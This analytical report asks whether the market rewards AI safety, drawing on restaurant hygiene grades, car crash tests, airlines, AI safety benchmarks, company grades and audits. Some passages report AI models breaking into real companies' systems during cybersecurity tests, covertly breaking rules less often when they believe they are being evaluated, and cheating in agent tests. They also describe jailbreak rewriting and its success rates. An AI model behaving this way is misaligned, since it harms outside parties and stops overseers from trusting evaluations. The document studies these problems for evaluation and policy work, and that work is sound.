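Anthropic therefore took less than three months to relax a rule that protected outsiders but burdened its customers. It didn't abandon monitoring, but pressure from customers and a rival led it to look for a version that burdened customers less. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a more private system, in which even OpenAI could not see customers' data while processing it. Competition seems to have helped privacy, which customers wanted, but put monitoring for misuse at risk.

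### Break-ins during safety tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and later disclosed a fourth. Meta and Google confirmed their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape.

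If customers paid for safety in general, these developers should have lost some business after such incidents, but there is no clear sign that they did. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter that included most of the disclosures. Growth was much slower than in the quarter before, but Mowshowitz's explanations for the slowdown do not include the break-ins.

Customers had several reasons not to react. Most had lost nothing, because the victims were outside companies. Those who worried could not easily find a leading developer with a clean record, since four had reported the same kind of failure. Customers with annual contracts might also wait until renewal to leave, so their departures would not yet appear in the figures.

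Anthropic's explanation of the incidents may have mattered too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty test setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. In September Anthropic published a harsher assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which judged the behaviour misaligned. A customer who relied on the first explanation would have worried less than one who waited for the September assessment.

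### A commercial asset or a brand

Thompson argues that Anthropic benefits from believing in its own commitment to safety, because that belief gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government. People who believe that a careful company must stay at the frontier can see winning customers as part of their mission. Safety could therefore be worth a lot to Anthropic even if no buyer paid extra for it.

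Eadicicco and Goldman draw a parallel with Apple that gives customers a larger role. Apple refused to help US investigators unlock the iPhone of a gunman from a 2015 mass shooting. It was heavily criticised at the time, but privacy later became part of its brand, and it now uses privacy to distinguish itself from Google. Refusing the Pentagon might help Anthropic's brand in the same way. But Apple was protecting a feature that every iPhone owner uses, while Anthropic was mostly protecting people who are not its customers.

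Critics think Anthropic's conduct no longer matches its safety brand. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition including the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, accused the company of presenting itself as the safe developer while racing to build AI that can improve itself. The coalition's announcement is titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes the company as losing allies who helped make it.

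None of this stopped the largest initial public offering in history. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes a similar point about earlier events. Anthropic's value rose by more than $900 billion after an outside safety grade for the company fell to 1.7 in October 2025, even though it also dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. This suggests that investors did not demand a binding promise. They may still have valued safety, because growth this large could hide a substantial penalty.

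Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices through some of its choices, including strict filtering of biological information, the delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. But he thinks other considerations forced the decision in several of these cases.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could partly answer this question from its sales records. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, the company exempted its latest Opus model from the 30-day data retention rule. Analysts could therefore compare how customers split their spending between Fable and Opus before and after September, when eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable.

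Suppose that regulated companies spent 20% of their Claude budgets on Fable before the change in data retention and 45% afterwards, while other companies went from 50% to 55%. Both groups got an improved version of Fable at the same time, so the other companies' 5-point rise is a rough estimate of the effect of the better model alone. The remaining 20 points of the regulated companies' rise would be the effect of the change in data retention, and would show how much business Fable had lost because of the original safeguard.

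The break-ins allow a similar comparison. Companies that let Claude operate their computer systems have more to fear from a model that breaks into systems without permission than companies that use Claude to draft letters. If the incidents damaged trust, the companies that let Claude operate their systems should renew less often or give the model less access. Analysts would need the same figures from other developers to separate the effect of the incidents from a general change in demand.

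Sales records can't completely isolate the effect of reputation, because Anthropic's safety research, models and prices all change together. Researchers could isolate it with an experiment in which people who buy AI for their companies choose between two offers with the same abilities, price and data terms, only one of which comes with independent evidence of safety. They could then raise the price of that offer until buyers no longer preferred it. They would have to run the experiment separately for evidence of fewer wrong answers and evidence of better resistance to misuse.

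## What safety ratings did in other markets

In 1998, Los Angeles County came close to running an experiment on the effect of showing customers safety ratings. Its health inspectors had scored restaurants' hygiene for years without showing customers the results. The county then began issuing letter-grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. Inspections changed little, so the main difference was what customers could see. Car makers and airlines have also had to decide whether to use safety as a selling point, and they made different choices.

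### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and the scheme began on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing only the numerical score. Each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory. By the end of the year, cities containing 80% of the county's restaurants had done so, while display remained voluntary elsewhere.

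Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but part of the rise came from changes in how inspectors awarded points. After adjusting for this, they estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary display by 3.25 points.

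Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. When display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Restaurant prices in the Los Angeles area seem to have fallen relative to other regions at the same time, so clean restaurants probably gained customers and did not charge more.

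Where display was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and a B or C did not do measurably worse. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers took a missing card to mean that inspectors had not visited yet, so an owner could hide a B without losing much business. In Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument, by contrast, customers would have held the missing card against the owner.

Restaurants could have posted their scores in the window before 1998, but apparently did not. One explanation is that they lacked a common format. A score of 91 on a homemade poster means little to a customer who has never seen another restaurant's score.

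Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation to spare them a B. According to the Transparency Policy Project (2015), the legal scholar Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), which also examines Los Angeles, warns that seemingly minor details of a grading scheme can lead regulators to favour the businesses they inspect. But Jin and Leslie also found 19% fewer violations involving the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. Inspectors would find these harder to ignore, so some of the improvement was probably real.

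### The disputed fall in illness

Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory display cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness estimate in 61% of the debates it identified.

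Ho and colleagues had at first believed the result. While planning a trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They therefore collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009, compared with 1995 to 1999 in the original study, and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

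The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, including Los Angeles, and peaked around 1994. The main cause appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Salmonella was therefore already declining across the south when Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. The original study had compared Los Angeles with all of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles and found the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

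Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, accept that the fall in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the cards may have made restaurants safer in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, call this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect was just as large everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants did not yet have a card.

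The outbreak is the better explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that customers and restaurants responded to the cards. But there is no good evidence that the cards reduced illness in Los Angeles. The evidence from New York is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared infections in the city with those in the rest of the state.

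The cards affected sales because the grade was simple, looked the same everywhere and had to hang where customers chose their meal, even if the owner objected. AI companies also receive letter grades, such as those from the Future of Life Institute, but they do not have to show them to customers. AI also has no equivalent of California's records of salmonella cases. Even with those records, the illness result went uncorrected for 16 years, so a mistaken belief in an AI safety grade could last a long time.

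### Ford's attempt to sell safety

American car buyers had no independent safety ratings in September 1955, when Ford made safety a main theme of its advertising. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety ads. A crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television. Ford also sent dealers brochures that compared crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets.

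By March 1956 Ford had turned from executive Robert McNamara's safety campaign back to advertising style and performance. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* recounts that Chevrolet was outselling Ford and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell". Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes a similar verdict to Ford's president, Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

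Ronan disagrees. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM), which makes Chevrolets, stayed at 50.8%. The whole industry had a poor year. Chevrolet had restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own, so Ford might have done worse without the campaign.

Sales of the optional equipment are better evidence, because each buyer had to decide whether to pay for it. Ford said that 45% of buyers ordered the padding, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Between 11% and 14% ordered seat belts, and supplies ran short because demand was much higher than expected. But in a Ford survey, only 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car. Some buyers would evidently pay for safety, but probably too few to offset the appeal of Chevrolet's new styling.

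Pressure from GM may also have helped end the campaign. Ronan repeats a claim by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes put people off driving and hurt sales of all cars. If so, Ford's decision to stop is weak evidence about what customers wanted.

Buyers who wanted safety also had trouble recognising it. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tested 39 brands of seat belt early in 1956, and 26 failed, including belts sold as options on new Chevrolets. The American Standards Association had begun work on a seat belt standard but gave up after the car makers' association opposed it.

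### Crash tests and the untested side

Car buyers can compare crash ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier, at 40 miles per hour. Such a crash misses most of the structure that normally absorbs the impact.

Within two years, 13 car makers had redesigned models to do better in small overlap crash tests, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014). They reinforced the passenger compartment, built energy-absorbing structures into the fenders, or added parts that push the car sideways off the obstacle. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Considers Passenger Side Crash Testing* later counted 97 vehicles with structural changes, and nearly three-quarters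 of them then earned a "good" rating.

Some of these changes did little to protect the front passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating, and the others ranged from acceptable to poor. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that some makers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. Becky Mueller, an engineer at the institute, told Green Car Reports that quick fixes on the driver's side were better than delaying improvements entirely. Her argument is reasonable because every moving car had a driver and many had no front passenger.

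The institute then began requiring a good or acceptable result on the passenger's side for its top award, starting with the 2018 model year. Makers had begun to adapt earlier, because the 2016 results suggested that a new test was coming. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) quotes Mueller as saying that many cars in the next group had better passenger airbags, apparently designed for that test and for another that the government was considering.

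Car makers respond to ratings, but these reports do not measure whether higher-rated cars sold better. Makers may have expected to gain customers or wanted to avoid bad publicity.

The big difference from 1956 is that cars now face a common test, run by an organisation that sells no cars and can change the test when carmakers design to it. AI has common tests too, but just as a carmaker can reinforce only the side of an SUV that is tested, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a published test but still answer them when they are reworded.

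### Why airlines keep quiet about safety

Airlines have a strong reason to be safe, but they rarely mention safety in advertisements. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am was an exception in the 1980s, when it ran a campaign to reassure passengers who feared hijackings and bombs. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

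Airlines also have few safety advantages to advertise, because most of them fly the same planes. In *When disasters happen, all airlines are affected* (Allington, 2015), the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia says that airlines never compete on safety and have no interest in raising doubts about a rival's pilots or equipment.

Even if one airline were much safer than another, their crash records might not show it. Suppose two airlines each make 500,000 flights a year. One has a fatal crash every 5 million flights on average and the other every 10 million. After ten years, the more dangerous airline will have had more fatal crashes in only about 47% of cases. The two will have had the same number in 35%, and the safer airline will have had more in 18%.

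When a crash does happen, it can hurt other airlines as well. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked at the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. If passengers switch to rivals, the airlines that compete most directly with the one that crashed should gain. If passengers become afraid of flying, all airlines should lose. The researchers separated these effects with an equation of the form

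$$R = a + b \cdot M$$

Here *R* is an airline's unusual share price movement after the crash and *M* is how much its markets overlap with those of the airline that crashed. A positive *b* indicates switching, and a negative *a* indicates damage to the whole industry. With invented values of −1% for *a* and 2% for *b*, an airline with no overlap loses 1%, one with half overlap sees no change, and one with complete overlap gains 1%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

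*Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety* found more mixed effects in data on US fares and passengers from 1984 to 1997. After a large airline crashed, passengers did not switch to other large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers. The other large airlines did not start price wars to exploit the crash. But after a small airline crashed, other small airlines raised their fares, perhaps because passengers now saw them as safer. A reputation for safety may therefore sometimes earn a premium, even if nobody advertises it.

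A shared reputation gives each company less reason to be careful, because its rivals bear part of the damage from its mistakes. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. AI developers may face the same temptation, since Anthropic expects that a serious incident at any of them could harm them all. A shared reputation can also lead an industry to raise its standards. Allington reports that within days of the Germanwings crash in March 2015, which raised fears about pilots deliberately crashing their planes, several airlines announced that they would always keep two people in the cockpit.

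Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's mistake by talking about safety, because doing so implies that AI as a whole is dangerous. She cites polls in which Americans have become more distrustful of AI, but the polls do not show that Anthropic's warnings caused this. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised. The airline comparison also fits consumers better than businesses, since a nervous passenger may prefer not to think about crashes, while a hospital choosing an AI model has to consider what could go wrong.

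Airlines can stay silent about safety partly because everyone hears about a crash and investigators look for its cause. Crashes are too rare to be a reliable way to rank airlines, but investigating them can still show the industry what to fix. AI has no comparable record of its failures.

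## Shared safety benchmarks and grades

When few accidents come to light, someone has to provoke failures and count them. A safety benchmark does this by putting a fixed set of questions to many models in the same way, so that buyers can compare the scores. AILuminate is the closest thing AI has to a standard crash test. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies, universities and other organisations.

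### How AILuminate turns bad answers into a grade

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a single top-level grade meant to help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" Testing a chatbot takes five steps:

1. MLCommons defines 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crime and weapons of mass destruction, and five are non-physical, such as hate and breaches of privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context.
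2. Contractors write prompts that try to draw out harmful answers. MLCommons publishes 12,000 of these for practice and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. Each is a single message from a user with bad intentions or in a vulnerable state, but with no great skill.
3. The chatbot answers the hidden prompts, and a panel of AI judges decides which answers break the rules. People check a small share of the decisions. MLCommons keeps the judges secret, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter out failing answers and get a perfect score with an unsafe model.
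4. The share of answers that break the rules is the violation rate, *S*.
5. MLCommons divides *S* by the violation rate of a reference system to get a ratio, *S*\*, which determines most of the grades.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | *S*\* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more |

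MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and using the worse of their scores. Small means under 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A grade of "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as a good free model of that size. If the reference rate is 2%, a model that breaks the rules in 2% of answers is Good, but if small models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, the same model becomes Fair without having changed.

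MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight were Good, two were Fair and one was Poor. Gemma 2 9b, a small model that Google lets anyone download, was Very Good, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o were only Good. A developer would have struggled to charge extra for a Very Good grade when customers could get a model with that grade for free.

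The grade also depends on how a company sets up the model. Mistral Large scored Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its answers, so the Good grade does not apply if a company deploys the model without the filter.

A hospital would learn little from these grades about whether a model gives correct advice, because Ghosh and colleagues exclude inaccurate medical advice from the test. The "specialised advice" hazard mainly concerns advice without a disclaimer, so a model could pass after recommending the wrong dose if it adds "ask your doctor", and could fail for giving the right dose without that warning.

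### Scores under deliberate attack

AILuminate's ordinary prompts don't represent skilled attackers, who use messages called jailbreaks to get round a model's safeguards. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 1,200 practice prompts with a range of publicly known jailbreak techniques, then tried the original and rewritten prompts on 39 open-weight models. The average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, so violations roughly doubled. Twenty-nine models dropped by one grade and six by two, and none scored above Good under attack.

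A grade of Good in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* is not very reassuring. The cut-offs imply that the reference system broke the rules in about 15.4% of its answers to the ordinary prompts, so a model could break them in more than a fifth of its answers and still be graded Good.

The judges' mistakes probably inflate these rates. Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges with human decisions. The judge that caught the most violations missed 11% of them and wrongly flagged 76% of acceptable answers. Another judge missed 85% of violations but wrongly flagged only 1% of acceptable answers. A third judge missed 37% and wrongly flagged 18%.

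Errors of this size can hide large differences between products. If one model breaks the rules in 1% of its answers and another in 2%, the third judge would report rates of about 18.6% and 19.1%. Ghosh and colleagues argue that errors matter less for grades because they also affect the reference system. That keeps the general level of the grades reasonable, but false alarms add almost the same amount to every model's score, so a model that breaks the rules twice as often as another gets nearly the same score. MLCommons describes the error rates in its jailbreak test as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", and it published the results without naming the models.

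Other testers name the models they test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up under the same attacks that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of less than $300 per model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. In its test of requests for help with chemical weapons, single jailbreak attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on the tracker.

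The difference between attack success rates of 1.4% and 5.7% is real, but it provides less protection than it seems to. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 12 attempts against the weaker model and about 50 against the stronger one. The better safeguard makes attacks slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker unless someone is monitoring for attacks.

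These tests show that a common benchmark can distinguish between leading products by how well they resist misuse. Honest customers have little reason to pay for that resistance, which makes it harder for a developer to charge more for it.

### How many clean answers a claim needs

Even with perfect judges, a test can rule out rare failures only if it is very large. Suppose a model breaks the rules with probability *p* on each prompt. The chance that it gives *n* acceptable answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

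$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a violation. If there is one violation, the tester needs about 4,700 answers to make the same claim. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million answers without a violation. A judge that wrongly flagged only one answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in that test, and somebody would have to check them all.

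AILuminate has 12,000 hidden prompts, which is enough to support an overall grade of Excellent. But if MLCommons divides them evenly among the 12 hazards, each hazard gets only 1,000. If a model answered all 1,000 prompts about weapons of mass destruction acceptably, the test would show only that its violation rate for that hazard was probably below 0.3%.

Ranking very safe models is even harder. The hospital in the earlier example needed 47,000 answers per model, about four times the size of the official test.

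The formula also assumes that future prompts will resemble the ones in the test. This can make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot how to build a bomb. It can also make a model look safer than it is against someone who keeps adjusting the question, because even a million safe answers to fixed prompts would be little evidence of how the model handles such an attacker. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

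### Grading the company instead of the model

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement and grades companies, not products. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas for nine developers. It used published documents, test results and news reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about from A+ to F, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

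| Company | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | yes |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | yes |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | no |
| xAI | F | F | F | no |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | no |
| Mistral | F | F | F | no |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems. The index therefore covers large-scale harm, which AILuminate barely covers. It also assesses things chatbot tests can't measure, such as whether employees can safely report a danger. The experts marked the leading companies down for weakening their pledges to pause.

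The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and cannot always tell poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit. xAI, which had taken part in the previous edition, did not answer this time and fell from a D to an F.

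The overall grade also includes much that has little to do with the product a customer would use. Only four of the 37 indicators cover how models score on safety tests. Meta ranks above Z.ai overall but below it on current harms, the area that includes those tests. A hospital that cared mainly about how the model behaves might therefore rank Z.ai higher. The grade also can't help a customer choose between two models from the same developer.

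Some indicators reward agreement with the grader. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy and still make a safe chatbot.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and several of its experts have strong public views, although it says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. One leads a group that lobbies for AI regulation, and another called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The experts may be harsher on companies that disagree with them, which would skew the ranking in a way that being equally harsh on everyone would not. For example, the index criticises Mistral partly because its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. Whether that is a serious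 failing or a reasonable position depends on how large those risks are. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed.

MLCommons has the opposite problem, because it is close to the companies it grades. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the working group behind AILuminate. One of the three chairs listed in Ghosh and colleagues' paper works for Google. Developers' engineers know a lot about how models fail, but they have an interest in a test their products can pass. The insurers behind the American crash tests, by contrast, lose money when an unsafe car gets a good rating.

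### Why good scores can be uninformative

On some tests, nearly every model does well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite of five benchmarks. If the score were a simple pass rate, a model at 0.90 would fail five times as often as one at 0.98, which could matter a lot. But Stanford HAI doubts that the tests are fine-grained enough to detect meaningful differences at this level.

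Models' scores differ much more on HELM AIR, another Stanford test, which is based on government regulations and company policies. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores from 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4. Similar scores can therefore result from an easy test and don't prove that the products are equally safe.

Developers can also choose which tests to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators of leading models had used only 12. It adds that developers who report safety results tend to pick a narrow set of tests. If five equally safe developers took 12 unrelated tests, and luck decided who came first in each, any one of them would have a 93% chance of coming first at least once and could truthfully advertise that result. According to Stanford HAI, almost all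 leading developers publish results on standard capability tests, but few do so for safety.

A developer that has to take a particular test may train its model for that test, so MLCommons hides the official prompts. It also discourages tricks such as refusing to discuss whole topics, and it can permanently ban developers that break its rules. But it relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce those rules. MLCommons also acknowledges that a developer could record the hidden prompts, because testing a model that runs on the developer's computers requires sending the prompts there.

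A model can also get a good score by refusing too much. A chatbot that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero and be useless. To account for this, Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each dangerous prompt with a similar harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless version. A hospital needs both figures to know how much a safeguard will interfere with its staff's work.

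A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models secretly broke rules less often when they believed they were being evaluated.

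A model's ability to recognise a test matters much more when the test checks whether an AI agent cheats on its work than when it is a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, which a model should refuse whether or not it is being tested. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs in tests for cheating, and the rate outside tests could be higher if the model sometimes realised it was being tested.

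Some safety scores may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it. Tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge followed it closely. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present the higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. But more capable models got worse safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

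Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, makes the criticism again, citing analyses in which many safety benchmarks correlate with capability. It also objects that AILuminate and similar tests consist of single messages, while real attackers keep trying. But capability doesn't explain the AILuminate and HELM AIR results very well. The small Gemma model beat much larger models on AILuminate, and Grok 4, one of the most capable models of its time, came last among the eight models in the institute's HELM AIR comparison.

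Low capability can also make a model look safe. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models gave harmless answers because they misunderstood the question. A customer who replaced such a model with a more capable version might get less safe answers.

### Whether buyers use the grades

There is no good public evidence that any hospital, bank or government agency has chosen an AI model because of its AILuminate grade. Purchasing decisions are mostly private, so some buyers may look at the grades without saying so. But MLCommons would have strong reason to publicise any such purchase.

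MLCommons' own statements suggest that use of AILuminate is limited at best. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to turn test results into a simple risk label for purchasing decisions, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, and invited organisations to "begin referencing" its benchmarks when they assess suppliers. In July, its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that banks still had little they could compare across AI suppliers, and that suppliers cite their own tests while each bank builds others. MLCommons wants banks to adopt shared benchmarks, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but it would hardly have described the market this way if banks were already relying on AILuminate.

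The AI Safety Index seems even less useful for choosing a supplier. Its recommendations are for developers, and no customer is publicly known to have switched suppliers because of a grade. The index may still affect developers through publicity or by influencing people they want to hire.

Buyers have good reasons to hesitate. MLCommons warns them in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* not to rely on the benchmark alone. The published grades for 2024 models do not help a bank choose among the models of late 2026. The bank may also want an agent that moves money or changes records. The agent's safety depends on the tools and permissions the bank gives it as well as on the model. In its July letter, MLCommons recommends testing the whole system for a defined job, with a list of permitted and prohibited actions, and stating which version the result covers and when it expires. The bank would learn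 much more from such a result than from a general grade, but fewer other buyers could use it, so fewer customers would share the cost of each test.

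## Independent audits of AI developers

A hospital may want to know whether a developer actually deletes patient records, or holds back a model that fails a safety test. Benchmarks cannot show this, so an auditor examines the developer's internal records and systems and interviews its staff. The auditor then gives an opinion that customers can use without seeing the evidence themselves.

### What an auditor can check

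Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a good test result for one product can mislead people about its developer. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones that may have fewer safeguards than the public product. After a test, it can loosen a filter or give the model a new tool, which changes how the product behaves even though the model is the same. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent that works through many small steps. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filters that produced the good test result.

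An auditor who sees all of a developer's test results will also notice if it advertises only the best one.

Audits are hard to compare because two auditors may have asked two companies different questions, whereas a benchmark scores every model on the same scale.

### From a company's claim to an auditor's opinion

A review METR (2026) published in May shows how an audit can work. In February, Anthropic had published a risk report on its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. One section claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research and development in any field.

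**Scope.** METR examined only that section. Its opinion therefore does not cover misuse by criminals or the protection of customers' data.

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR also used some that it had received for an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the main unpublished evidence behind Anthropic's claim: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the model.

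METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument itself had a gap, because AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

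Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers can see what Anthropic got wrong before METR intervened.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did the lack of any public reports since the model's release that it had automated a key field.

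The model was probably safe in this respect, but its developer had not shown that it was, and no one could have told the difference from a benchmark score.

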